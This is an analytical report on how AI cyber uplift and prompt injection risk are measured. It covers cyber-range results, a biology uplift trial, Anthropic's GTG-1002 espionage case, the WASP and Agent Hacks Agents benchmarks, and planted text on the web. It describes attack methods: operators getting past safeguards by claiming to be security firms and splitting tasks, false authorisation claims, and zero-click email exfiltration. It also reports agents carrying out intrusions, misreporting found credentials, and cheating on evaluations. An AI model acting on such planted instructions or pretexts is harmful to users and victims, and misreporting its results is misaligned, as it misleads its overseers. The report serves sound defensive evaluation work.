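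In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported the first complete run. Anthropic's Mythos Preview finished in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. By May, a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gave an earlier count of 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. Differences of this size mean little, because 3 successes in 10 are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%. The overall direction is clearer, since GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 nearly complete the simulation in AISI's July results, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

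AISI acknowledges that the range has no defenders or defensive tools and does not penalize the agent for actions that would set off an alarm. It therefore wrote that it could not say for sure whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems.

The missing alarms could make a large difference. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the 32 steps carries a 5% chance that a defender notices and throws the attacker out. The chance of getting through all 32 unnoticed is 0.95^32, or about 19%, so an agent that finishes 60% of its runs on the undefended range would finish about 12% if it were defended. This treats the steps as independent and assumes that the agent doesn't learn to avoid notice, which a good human attacker would do.

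AISI has known about this gap since at least February 2025, when Ghanem (2025) said in a talk, *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, that older hacking tests represented defensive monitoring poorly, and described plans for ranges with defensive tooling. AISI's ranges still had no active defenders in July 2026, and its list of posts as of 26 October announces no results from a defended range. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) treats the lack of opposition as an explicit test condition, which it calls "static". In that condition, an attacking agent took over both simulated networks, one of them with the help of default passwords and reused credentials.

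Tests on real software are less artificial. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a September 2026 evaluation by Irregular, a security company working with OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges built on real systems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large increase in capability, but it still doesn't measure uplift.

"The Last Ones" provides only part of the comparison needed to measure uplift. For an expert, the 20-hour estimate is a rough time baseline. For a beginner who could never finish alone, almost any completed run would count as uplift. But AISI's own staff directed the agent and gave it network access, so the results don't show whether a beginner could find a way in, get past the safeguards and keep the agent on course. AISI also reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, which is another reason to be careful with completion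 rates.

### A randomised trial with a comparison group

Biology has a better example of measuring uplift. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use language models as well as the internet. The other 76 had only the internet, and the researchers blocked AI tools on their devices, including AI summaries in search engines. For eight weeks, the participants worked on five laboratory tasks that together model the construction of a virus from a known genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

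Of those with language models, 4 (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 (6.6%) of those without. The uplift was −1.4 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

A null result from nine successes is weak evidence that the models don't help. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% with the models and 18.8% without, but novices found the work far harder than expected. At the observed rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

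Other measures suggested a modest benefit. In growing cells, one of the core tasks, 68.8% of the group with language models succeeded, against 55.3% of the other group, and they did so about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in an unplanned analysis and estimated that the models multiply the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes both a reduction in success and an increase large enough to be a serious concern.

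The trial tested chat assistance from mid-2025 models with safety classifiers off. Participants typed questions and did the laboratory work by hand, so the trial is not direct evidence about agents that run software for the user, or about 2026 models. It also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single language model, and novices often could not get accurate answers from the models on the harder tasks. Better models or more practiced users might change this. Hong and colleagues warn against reading their estimate as the worst case.

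Even so, this is the only one of these designs that shows what similar people achieved without the models. The same design could work for hacking, with beginners randomly assigned to attack a practice network with or without an agent. But a control group barred from using any AI would no longer reflect beginners' best alternative to the agent, because in 2026 they can download an open-weight model.

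### GTG-1002 and evidence from real use

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the misuse of an agent against real organisations. Laboratory studies can't show whether such misuse happens or whether it works against real defences. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, for espionage. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and considers it Chinese state-sponsored. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. Human operators chose the targets. Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work and that the operators stepped in at perhaps four to six critical points in each campaign.

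The operators got past the active safeguards by claiming to work for legitimate security firms and splitting the attack into small tasks that looked harmless individually. AgentHarm's requests are openly malicious and lack this kind of disguise. The campaign's length and intensity eventually led to its detection, and Anthropic banned the accounts as it found them over the next ten days.

Outside researchers can check very little of this account. The report names no victims and includes no technical indicators, such as network addresses or file traces, that other security teams could look for in their own records. It doesn't give an exact number of successes or describe how well the targets defended themselves. Readers also lacked the data to catch Anthropic's mistake about the attack's speed. Its summary first claimed "thousands of requests per second", which a correction the next day changed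 to thousands of requests, "often multiple per second", a rate roughly a thousand times lower.

The 80% to 90% figure is also hard to interpret. Anthropic sees only what passes through Claude, so it can't observe the hours that people spent building the attack software or planning elsewhere. In one of the report's two worked examples, Claude works for one to four hours and the human for two to ten minutes. In the other, Claude works for two to six hours and the human for five to twenty minutes. The human share of the time in these examples is only about 3% to 5%, well below the 10% to 20% of total effort that the report estimates overall. The rapid requests are good evidence that software was sending them, but weaker evidence about who made the important decisions.

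The report also gives no baseline for measuring uplift. The group was well resourced and relied mostly on open-source hacking tools, which skilled people can run without Claude, so its main gain was probably speed. Anthropic says the work would have taken a human team "vast amounts of time" but gives no figure. Claude also claimed to have found passwords that didn't work and presented public information as secret, so the operators had to check its results, which used up some of whatever time the group saved. The success of a state-sponsored team is weak evidence for Anthropic's suggestion that less experienced groups could now mount attacks like this one, though they may well be able to.

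If Anthropic's account is accurate, the case still shows that an agent did much of the work in real intrusions while its developer's safeguards were running, which a simulated network can't show. It doesn't show how common this is. A public catalogue of threat reports tags Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report with 37 GTG labels, but any such count depends on both how much misuse there is and how well the company detects it. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer would not appear in the count.

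## From a demonstration to an attack that works on strangers

GTG-1002 broke into real organisations, but most published prompt injections have only hijacked agents that the researchers set up themselves. Knowing where such an attack has worked so far helps readers judge whether it would also work on a stranger's invoice assistant.

| Where the attack worked | What this proves | What it leaves open |
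|---|---|---|
| In a constructed prompt, where the researcher pasted the planted text into the model's input | The model can mistake this text for an instruction | Whether an agent would ever read the text or have the tools to act on it |
| In a simulation, where an agent carried out the attacker's action | The agent can complete the attack as well as start it | Whether a real product's controls would have stopped it |
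| In a real product, on the researcher's own account | The product's defences failed for that version, configuration and request | Whether other people's settings, data and requests allow the same attack |
| On an unknown user's account, with default settings and no feedback to the attacker | The attack works without the researcher's help | How many people are exposed, and whether anyone will bother to attack them |
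| In use, outside research | Somebody tried it, or succeeded if there is a confirmed victim | How often it works |

A later row doesn't always imply the earlier ones. For example, researchers can find prompt injection in use on a website even if no model has ever followed the injected text.

### Starting the attacker's task and finishing it

An agent in a simulation may start the attacker's task and never finish it. *WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) measured starting and finishing separately for agents that browse the web.

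WASP uses working copies of GitLab, a site for software projects, and of a forum like Reddit. The attacker can open an issue or write a post or comment, but can't change the page layout or edit what other people wrote. The 21 attacker goals include deleting the user's project, making the attacker one of its owners and changing the email address on the user's account. WASP combines each goal with two harmless user requests and two ways of planting the attacker's text, which makes 84 cases.

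A language model read each agent's reasoning and actions and judged whether the agent had strayed from the user's task. A program then checked whether the site was in the state the attacker wanted. According to Pinjari and Saint-Germain's summary, the attacks diverted agents in 17% to 86% of cases but achieved the attacker's full goal in at most 16%. The counts below are calculated from the published rates.

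| Model | Left the user's task | Completed the attacker's goal | Completed, as a share of those that left |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, with screenshots | 36 of 84 | 3 of 84 | 8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 45 of 84 | 3 of 84 | 7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49 of 84 | 5 of 84 | 10% |
| o1, developer's rules labelled "developer" | 49 of 84 | 13 of 84 | 27% |
| o1, developer's rules labelled "system" | 72 of 84 | 14 of 84 | 19% |

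Evtimov and colleagues went through GPT-4o's runs by hand and found that the agent's first action served the attacker in nearly half of them. After that, it sometimes went back to the user's request, but often it clicked on things that helped neither the user nor the attacker. They call this "security by incompetence". OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, completed far more of the attacks it started.

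The two o1 rows also show that the diversion rate can be a poor measure of damage. Changing the label on the developer's rules raised the number of diverted runs from 49 to 72 but added only one completed attack.

This distinction is easy to lose when citing the benchmark. *When Bots Take the Bait* (2026), a paper on deceptive web pages, reports that WASP found "attack success rates" between 16% and 86%. That is the range for diverted agents, but a reader could easily take it to mean that attackers achieved their goals up to 86% of the time. The lowest count of diverted runs (GPT-4o with a protective prompt) and the highest count of completed attacks (o1) happen to be the same, 14 of 84.

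Even the 14 completed attacks had some help, because the testers sent the agent to the poisoned page and the attacker in these runs knew what the user had asked for.

### Whether newer agents have closed the gap

The rate that matters to a victim is a product of two others:

share of attacks completed = (share of agents diverted) × (share of diverted agents that finish)

With the "system" label, o1 started 86% of the attacks and finished 19% of those, for an overall attack success rate of about 17%. Since then, the share finished has probably risen and the share started has probably fallen. The strongest models have completed AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated network, so it would be unwise to rely on a hijacked agent failing to navigate a settings page. They have also become harder to divert, and contestants in the Gray Swan contest succeeded in only 0.5% of their attempts on Claude Opus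 4.5. A model that started only 2% of attacks but finished 90% of those would have an overall rate of 1.8%, well below o1's.

Rerunning WASP on 2026 models would give a direct answer, but Pinjari and Saint-Germain were still citing the 2025 figures in September 2026. The nearest substitute is *Agent Hacks Agents* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026), which counts an attack as successful only if it causes the harmful outcome. One of its three test sets, AgentDyn, uses only indirect injection, in shopping, GitHub and everyday tasks. On AgentDyn, the paper's attacks succeeded 25.0% of the time against agents in Claude Code and 20.2% against agents in Codex. For individual models, successes ranged from 5 of 56 cases (Kimi K2.6 in Codex) to 23 of 56 (DeepSeek V4 Pro in Codex).

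Those averages are higher than anything in WASP, but the tasks, attacks and models all differ, so the comparison is loose. Still, it suggests that attacks on agents running on good open-weight models no longer fail just because the agents can't carry out the attacker's task.

### Automated discovery in Claude Code and Codex

Mao and colleagues had an AI agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, research and write these attacks instead of writing them by hand. Before writing an attack, the agent commits to a hypothesis about why it should work, including what observation would refute it. It then writes the attack and runs it on the target in a fresh sandbox. A separate sub-agent reads the record of the run and decides whether the hypothesis explains what happened.

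One hypothesis was that a target will accept a claim of ownership instead of proof that the user may use a password or key. A target that checked the claim would have disproved this hypothesis, which held in all eight tests.

The system keeps an explanation after at least three confirmations, if at least one of the attacks behind it caused real harm in the sandbox and

(confirmations + 1) / (tests + 2) ≥ 0.6

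The search produced 117 such explanations. The largest group, 29 in all, are false claims of authorisation. Another 23 split a harmful job into steps that each look routine, such as a series of small edits that together remove a security check.

The final test is closer than most to an attack on a stranger, because the system gets only one attempt at each new case and no feedback. It succeeded in 47.0% of cases on average, compared with 32.8% for the best rival method. But that average includes attacks sent by the user, which succeeded about three-quarters of the time on one test set, so the figures for AgentDyn are more relevant to the invoice assistant. Attacks already published with AgentDyn succeeded 10.7% of the time in Claude Code and 5.4% in Codex.

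Some of the advantage over rival methods could come from using stronger models to search for attacks, since the rivals used Qwen 3.7 Max. When Mao and colleagues ran their system with Qwen 3.7 Max, it still succeeded in 33.9% of AgentDyn cases against DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with 23.2% for the best rival.

They also found that success during the search doesn't predict success afterwards. In one setting, removing the sub-agent that audits the collected explanations barely changed the success rate during discovery, from 74.0% to 72.5%, but lowered the rate on new cases by 17.8 percentage points. A researcher who reports only an attack's success rate during tuning may therefore overstate how well it will work on new cases.

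The explanations transferred fairly well between products. Those found in Claude Code gave a 37.7% success rate in Codex, and those found in Codex gave 40.8% in Claude Code. These rates are 6 to 9 percentage points lower than with explanations found in the target product. This test differs from the one by Nguyen and colleagues, who replayed the same attacks word for word in a new harness, because here the system wrote a new attack for each case.

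The title says "production agents", and Claude Code and Codex are real products, but they were tested with open-weight models from MiniMax, Moonshot and DeepSeek, on benchmark tasks in sandboxes. A customer who uses Claude Code with Anthropic's own model is using a different system from the one tested. The attacker also knew the task and which agent it was attacking. These results therefore fall between a simulation and a test of a real product.

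Mao and colleagues also used their explanations to design repairs, such as making the agent check authorisation before a privileged action. Together the repairs cut the success rate of the user-sent attacks by 41 percentage points, to about 35%. They measured this on attacks written before the repairs existed, so an attacker who knew about the repairs might do better.

### From the researcher's account to a stranger's

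EchoLeak, the email attack on Microsoft Copilot, revealed a vulnerability in a real product. A simulation couldn't have shown this because it leaves out the filters and permissions Microsoft had put around the model. In a 2025 paper, Pavan Reddy and Aditya Gujral call EchoLeak a "zero-click" exploit, meaning that the victim doesn't have to click on anything.

That removes one of the usual obstacles to attacking strangers, but the assistant still has to read the email. Whether it does depends on what the user asks for and what else is in the mailbox. On a test account, the researcher controls both and can send the email again if the first attempt fails. The ChatGPT attack that worked half the time had the same limitation, since OpenAI measured that rate for one particular request.

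EchoLeak's CVE doesn't prove that the attack would work on strangers either, because a product can have a flaw that nobody has used against a customer. Microsoft also runs Copilot as a service and can change it for every customer at once, so an attack that works on a researcher's account may stop working everywhere within days.

To show that an attack works on strangers, a researcher would need to test it on people who are using the product as usual, with its default settings, and who don't know what to expect. The attacker would send one message and get no feedback. Researchers can't simply do this to the public, but they can finalise the attack before the test, leave the product's defences on and draw the user requests from a source the attacker hasn't seen. The single attempts in *Agent Hacks Agents* used attacks finalised beforehand, and the small test by Kurakin and colleagues on Google's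 commercial service left the defences on.

### Planted text on the public web

Another approach is to look for attacks that other people have already launched. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and Pellegrino searched about half of the October 2025 Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. This covered 1.2 billion web addresses. They also searched two services that scan internet-connected machines. They kept 15,387 real instances after checking the 31,206 matches, many of which were tutorials and articles about prompt injection.

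Only 12,075 of these came from the 1.2 billion addresses. They were on 9,676 pages, or about 8 in every million. The rest came from searches aimed at prompt injection, so they can't show how common it is.

Khodayari and colleagues then sorted the instances by aim. An instance can have more than one aim, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Aim | Instances | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 58% |
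| Protect personal or copyrighted material from automated reuse | 4,093 | 27% |
| Detect AI visitors, for example by asking them to include a certain word | 3,096 | 20% |
| Override earlier instructions, with no clear further purpose | 2,632 | 17% |
| Promote a product, source, review or job candidate | 1,521 | 10% |
| Steal data | 13 | 0.1% |

Most of these injections come from website owners and are aimed at companies that scrape their pages. In the Common Crawl data, the site's own operator had planted 81% of the instances. Comments and other posts by users, the channel available to the attacker in WASP, accounted for 1.8%. Just 54 templates cover 95% of the instances, and the most common one only asks for random numbers.

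About 70% of the instances were in places that a browser never displays, such as comments in the page's code, metadata and HTTP headers (technical information that a server sends along with a page). A site owner who wants to address machines has good reason to put the message there, so the placement doesn't prove an intent to hide it from people. Roughly half of all the instances were in HTTP headers, where they have no effect on an agent that receives only the text of a page.

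Khodayari and colleagues tested whether the planted texts work by asking 13 models to summarise 100 pages, each in four formats. The models followed the planted text in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was highest, at 8.0%, when small models received plain text. Plain text removes the clues that an instruction was hidden, so the instruction looks like any other sentence on the page. Closed commercial models followed the planted text in 0.6% of runs across all formats.

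Some of the low rates reflect errors rather than resistance. Models given the server's full response followed the text only 0.2% of the time, but about a quarter of those runs ended in an error, often because the page was too long for the model. The models also had no tools, so this is evidence from constructed prompts, even though the texts came from real websites.

Researchers at Google did a similar search in April 2026. They looked for common phrases in several monthly versions of Common Crawl, had Gemini judge the intent of each match and checked the results by hand. They found pranks, attempts to promote a business, requests to stay away and helpful notes on how to summarise a page. One site contained text meant to send agents to a page that never finishes loading.

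They also found a few attempts to steal data and some instructions to delete everything on the user's machine. Most looked like experiments or jokes by individual site owners, and the researchers thought the deletion attempts unlikely to work. The number of malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no totals, so the rise could be from 100 cases to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200.

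The security company Forcepoint published its own evidence of real attacks in the same week. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* covered both reports and described the web as "slowly but surely filling up" with traps for agents. Such traps are still rare, at 8 pages in a million.

Neither Google nor Khodayari and colleagues identify a victim. Their method can't find one, because an archived page contains the instruction but doesn't record who read it or what happened next. A confirmed case would need records from the victim's side showing that the agent read the text and then did something the user hadn't asked for, and that this caused a loss.

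### An estimate of victims

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attacker emails a malicious invoice to 10,000 firms. At 20% of them, an agent that can make payments reads it. The model follows the planted text in 5% of those cases, and 30% of the resulting payments get past outer controls such as payment limits and approval screens.

10,000 × 0.20 × 0.05 × 0.30 = 30 victims

Each factor needs different evidence. Researchers can estimate the 5% from constructed prompts and simulations, and the 30% from tests of a real product. They need data on what strangers' agents read to estimate the 20%, and data on what attackers do to estimate the 10,000. A paper that reports only the 5% success rate leaves the other three factors unknown.

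If an agent with access to payments reads the invoice at only 1% of the firms, the expected number of victims falls from 30 to 1.5. The model is no safer, and its benchmark score would be the same. A firm that reads about a low number of victims should therefore ask whether the agents resisted the attack or there were few agents to attack.

The 30 is also an average, and the real outcome could be far from it. If all the firms use the same product with the same settings, the same check may apply to all 100 payments that the agents try to make. The 30% could then be the chance that the check misses this particular invoice, so either all 100 firms would lose money or none would. An attacker who makes repeated attempts on their own copy of the product can raise both the 30% and the 5%.

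### "Possible", "imminent" and "impractical"

EchoLeak showed that one email could get files out of Copilot, but a working demonstration doesn't by itself mean that a wave of attacks is coming. An attack also needs somebody who expects it to pay better than ordinary fraud. Researchers published methods for stealing data through prompt injection in 2025, and Google found no significant use of them on the web pages it searched. The gap between publication and use may therefore be long, at least on the public web.

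The gap between a demonstration and an attack that works on strangers could also get shorter. Google expects more attacks, and more sophisticated ones, because agents can now carry out harmful actions more reliably and attackers are using agents to automate their own work. *Agent Hacks Agents* supports the idea that automation reduces the work involved, since its system needed an average of fewer than 75 trial attacks for each combination of product, model and test set. This reduction is a good reason to expect more attacks, but it doesn't show when they will come.

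The absence of observed attacks is only informative if people have looked in the right places, but others take it as proof that an attack is impractical. Khodayari and colleagues treat their count as a lower bound because their search misses pages behind a login, instructions in images or unfamiliar wording, and sites that show the planted text only to AI agents. Web archives also don't include private email, which EchoLeak used and which a stranger would use to reach the invoice assistant. An attack may also be rare because few firms have given an agent access to payments so far, which could change quickly.

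Successful attacks can also go unnoticed. Suppose each victim independently has a 1% chance of discovering the attack and making it public. With 30 victims, the chance that no case becomes public is 0.99^30, or about 74%. With 1,000 victims, it is about 0.004%. Under these assumptions, a lack of public reports would be good evidence against a large campaign but almost no evidence against a small one.

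## What a paper must report for its claim to be checked

The estimate of 30 victims used a 5% success rate against the model and a 30% chance of getting past the product's outer controls. A firm that uses such figures from a published paper also relies on the researchers' choice of attacker, settings and scoring. It can judge those choices only if the paper describes them.

### A 2019 checklist for image classifiers

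*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) contains a checklist for papers that defend image classifiers against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to cause a mistake. Other researchers had broken most such defences soon after publication, and Carlini and colleagues thought poor testing was a large part of the reason.

Their list begins with a threat model that states the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Without one, they argue, nobody can refute a claim of robustness, or anyone can. An attacker who may rewrite the model's parameters defeats every defence, for example. Several other items apply equally well to agents:

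- Attack the complete defence, with an attacker who knows how it works.
- Report how well the system does its ordinary job when nobody is attacking.
- Plot the attack success rate against the attacker's budget, far enough to reach 100%.
- Release the code and the exact model tested.

The third item also helps readers check the attack itself. An attacker with nearly unlimited power should almost always win, so if the curve levels off at 10%, the attack probably has a bug.

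Carlini and colleagues call the items on their checklist "neither necessary nor sufficient" and warn against following them blindly. A later version of *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018), a paper on training classifiers to resist attacks, shows why. It addresses each item, but its answer on the threat model says that the defence has no attack detector or denoiser and no information about how the attacks work, and omits the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities.

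Standard labels such as "white-box" and "black-box" don't fully specify a threat model. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* pointed out in 2018 that researchers used such terms for slightly different threat models.

### What to add for agents

Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, define the object under test as

*S* = (*M*, *H*, *E*, *U*)

where *M* is the model, *H* the harness, *E* the environment it acts in and *U* the user or institution that gives it authority. They want security claims to state the model and harness versions, the permissions, the inference budget (how much computation the model may use) and the exact trust boundary, along with both task performance and attack outcomes. For agent evaluations in general, they propose a minimum of six items:

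1. The exact model, its settings and its reasoning budget.
2. The harness, including prompts, memory, tools and retries.
3. The environment, including how it resets between runs, which credentials and network access the agent has, and whether the test affected live systems or other people.
4. Separate counts of outcomes that the agent attempted, completed, completed within policy and completed with outside verification.
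5. Repeated trials, with costs, delays, human interventions and the severity of failures.
6. Records of the agent's actions, as far as privacy and security allow.

These six don't cover the attacker, and the 2019 checklist doesn't cover the harness, so a prompt injection paper needs both.

Some recent papers report much of this. *On Task, Off Track* (2026), a benchmark of attacks close to the user's own task, lets the attacker add text at marked places in a document, message or tool result, but not edit, delete or reorder existing content. The program that writes the attacks has no access to the model's internals, but it receives the user's request, an example of an acceptable result and the test's validation criteria. A stranger sending a malicious invoice would have none of this information. Because the paper lists it, readers can allow for the difference.

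*Beyond Instruction Override* gives the full identifier of each model and sets the temperature, which controls how random the output is, to 0. Each run ends when the model replies without calling a tool, or at 500 messages. The agent has no system prompt unless the defence under test supplies one. This detail is easy to omit, but it makes the undefended agent simpler than a real invoice assistant, which would normally have a system prompt. Nguyen and colleagues start each run in a fresh container and set a turn limit, a spending cap and a network policy.

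### What a conference requires

Both lists are advice, so a researcher can ignore them and still publish. Conference rules have more force. USENIX's *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026) gives the rules, as revised on 7 July 2026, for the 2027 USENIX Security Symposium, a major computer security conference.

| Item | Status at USENIX Security 2027 |
|---|---|
| An "Open Science" appendix that lists code, data and other artifacts, or explains why the researchers can't provide them | Required at submission |
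| Public release of every submitted artifact that can be public | Condition of acceptance |
| A check by a committee that the artifacts work and reproduce the results | Optional |
| A discussion of ethics in an appendix | Strongly encouraged, no longer mandatory |

USENIX's call for papers accepts adversarial risk as a reason to keep an artifact private, so a team can withhold working attack text. Reviewers may still see the text in confidence, but later readers can't rerun the test. USENIX has also stopped taking replication submissions, which removes one incentive to repeat another team's experiment.

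The summary of requirements in the USENIX call for papers does not list model versions or attack budgets. Reviewers judge papers on scientific rigor and correctness, so they can still object when a paper omits these details. In separate guidance on machine-learning papers, USENIX names prompt injection as a relevant topic and says the chairs will reject out-of-scope papers without full review.

### What reviews of the literature find missing

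Wang and colleagues found that 14 of the 37 attack papers they examined use optimisation, where a program searches for wording that works. Papers on defences and benchmarks still test mainly against fixed templates, which Wang and colleagues say creates a "false sense of security".

The paper introducing the AgentPI benchmark found that most other benchmarks spell out the whole task in the user's request, which favours defences that cut the agent off from what it reads. AgentPI has five types of task in which the agent must act on what it finds, such as a configuration file, and includes attacks designed for those tasks. None of the eight defences tested combined trustworthiness, useful work and speed, and some raised costs to as much as three times the baseline.

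Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, sorted 116 papers by the part of the system under threat and by how long the attack takes to do harm. Attacks on groups of agents and on the surrounding supply chain account for 26 of the papers. Only 9 of Chu's 144 classifications combine those two layers, or governance, with attacks that build up across sessions or have no single moment of attack. Chu found no benchmark for such slow attacks at any layer, but at least one now exists. Trojan Hippo, one of the nine benchmarks that Chang and colleagues examined, tests conditional attacks through memory. Chu did all the sorting alone and treats each count as accurate only to within about one paper.

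The reviews differ on the balance between attack and defence papers. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2025) reports 3.9 attack papers for each defence paper among 85 studies, while Wang and colleagues collected 37 attack papers and 41 defence papers. Wang and colleagues cover only prompt injection and include work on plain language models, so the two ratios needn't match. Hossain and colleagues also rated the papers they reviewed from 0 to 5, with averages of 4.1 for a clear threat model, 3.5 for reproducibility and 2.9 for real-world applicability. These are rough judgements, but they suggest that researchers describe their attackers better than they enable others to repeat the test.

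A paper should report a detector's false alarm rate alongside the share of attacks it catches at the same setting. For defences that reject inputs, Carlini and colleagues recommend a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which shows both rates at every threshold. Suppose an invoice detector on a strict setting catches 95% of attacks and flags 80 of 2,000 harmless invoices. On a relaxed setting, it catches 70% and flags 4. A paper that reported 95% detection and 4 false alarms would be misleading, because neither setting achieves both.

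A single count of successes can also hide how far the attacks got. If 100 malicious invoices lead the assistant to attempt 20 payments, the payment tool accepts 8, and the bank's records show that 3 went through, then the attack success rate is 20%, 8% or 3%, depending on which step counts as success. Zhu and Cai propose separate counts, which would show all three.

### Attempts, scenarios and users

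The same weakness can be described by very different percentages. Suppose a tester makes 50 attempts in each of 40 scenarios, and 20 of the 2,000 attempts succeed, all in the same two scenarios. The attack success rate is 1% if counted by attempt and 5% if counted by scenario. If those two scenarios involve a request to "pay everything due", and 60% of customers make that request every week, then 60% of customers are exposed.

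Dropping runs that end in a software error also changes the result. If 500 of the 2,000 attempts ended that way, leaving them out raises the rate from 1% to 1.3%. Either choice is defensible, but the paper has to report which one the tester made.

Averages over several attacks can also understate the danger. Say attack A works in 10 of 100 cases and attack B works in 10 different ones. Let *s*(*x*, *a*) be 1 if attack *a* succeeds in case *x*, and 0 otherwise. Reporting only the better attack gives

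max over *a* of [average over *x* of *s*(*x*, *a*)] = 10%

while an attacker who can try both gets

average over *x* of [max over *a* of *s*(*x*, *a*)] = 20%

Carlini and colleagues recommend the second calculation. It suits an attacker who can test both texts on a private copy, but overstates the threat from one who must choose one text without testing it.

### Judges that miscount

When a language model decides whether an attack succeeded, its mistakes become part of the result. Let *p* be the true success rate, *t* the share of real successes that the judge recognises and *f* the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The measured rate is

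*t* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*)

A fairly good judge might record 90% of successful attacks (*t*) and 2% of failed ones (*f*) as successes. If the true success rate is 50%, the measured rate is 46%, which is close enough for most purposes. If the true rate is 1%, the measured rate is 2.9%, and more than two-thirds of the recorded successes are mistakes. The judge is therefore much less reliable for a well-defended agent than for a weak one.

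Researchers can correct for this if they know *t* and *f*, but small audits don't measure *f* precisely enough. If a person checks 100 failed attacks and finds that the judge counted two as successes, the true *f* could plausibly be from about 0.2% to 7%.

*Language Model Agents Under Attack* (2025) is a benchmark of customer-service agents facing users who try to profit at the company's expense. It found that its automatic judges affected the results, and it recommends reporting how often judges agree, how the results change with the threshold for success, and how the judge's verdicts compare with people's on a small sample. It also cites evidence that an attack can manipulate the judge.

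*Beyond Instruction Override* takes three votes from Claude Sonnet 4 at temperature 0 on the checks that need a language model. Repeated votes can reduce random errors, but there should be few of those at temperature 0, and voting won't correct a mistake the model makes consistently. Claude Sonnet 4 is also one of the five agents tested, so readers may want to see human checks of its runs as an agent in particular.

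### Closed models that change after the test

A vendor can update a closed model without changing the product's name. Suppose one team attacks the invoice assistant in March and succeeds in 12 of 100 cases, and another repeats the test in September and succeeds in 3. The vendor may have improved the model, added a filter or trained on the March attacks. If it trained on those attacks, reworded ones could still work as well as before. The second team can't tell which of these happened, and it can't test the March version unless the vendor still offers it.

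Exact model identifiers help readers tell which version was tested. In *Beyond Instruction Override*, the identifiers for the two Claude models include a date, but those for Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 do not. Even if an identifier includes a date, the vendor can separately change the filters around the model. A team that tests a commercial product should therefore also report the test dates and keep records of each run, so that others can check whether the team scored the attacks correctly even after the product has changed.

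### What zero successes can establish

Suppose the invoice assistant's model resists all 629 pairs in the first version of AgentDojo. Its true attack success rate, *p*, could still be above zero. The chance that *n* independent trials all fail is again (1 − *p*)^*n*, and the 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*, so

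*p* ≈ 3/*n*

With 629 trials, the bound is about 0.5%. To get it down to 0.1%, a tester would need about 3,000 trials without a success.

The AgentDojo pairs aren't fully independent, because they combine only 97 user tasks with a limited set of attacker goals. If all the pairs that share a user task succeeded or failed together, there would be only 97 independent trials, and the bound would be about 3%. The real bound probably lies between that and the bound for fully independent pairs.

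The bound also applies only to attacks drawn in the same way as those in the test. The 40 AgentDojo attacks tested on GPT-5.6-Luna all failed, which gives an upper bound of about 7% on the success rate for attacks like them. When Chang and colleagues rewrote the attacks, 17.5% succeeded.

More trials of the same kind wouldn't solve this. Carlini and colleagues point out that a system that fails once in a billion random inputs has less than a 0.1% chance of failing in a million random tests. An attacker doesn't choose inputs at random and may go straight to one that causes a failure.

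### A vague claim about the invoice assistant, rewritten

Suppose the vendor advertises that the assistant "blocks 99% of prompt injections". A complete version of that claim, based on the invented test with 2,000 attempts, might read as follows.

| Item | Complete claim |
|---|---|
| Attacker | A stranger who can send one email with one attachment and doesn't know the bookkeeper's request |
| Knowledge and budget | Knows the defences and sees the replies on a private copy; 50 attempts per scenario, revised after each failure |
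| System | Dated model and harness versions, tested 1–12 September 2026; detector and $5,000 payment limit on, supplier-record check off, simulated user approves every payment |
| Success | Money reaches the attacker's account in the test bank's records, as checked by code |
| Result | 20 of 2,000 attempts (1%), in 2 of 40 scenarios (5%, with a 95% interval of about 0.6% to 17%); failed runs included |
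| Ordinary work | 176 of 200 harmless tasks completed, against 182 with the detector off; 14 of 2,000 harmless invoices flagged at the same detector setting |
| Not tested | Colleagues, tool makers, attacks through memory and later versions of the product |

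## How a prompt injection flaw is reported, fixed and announced

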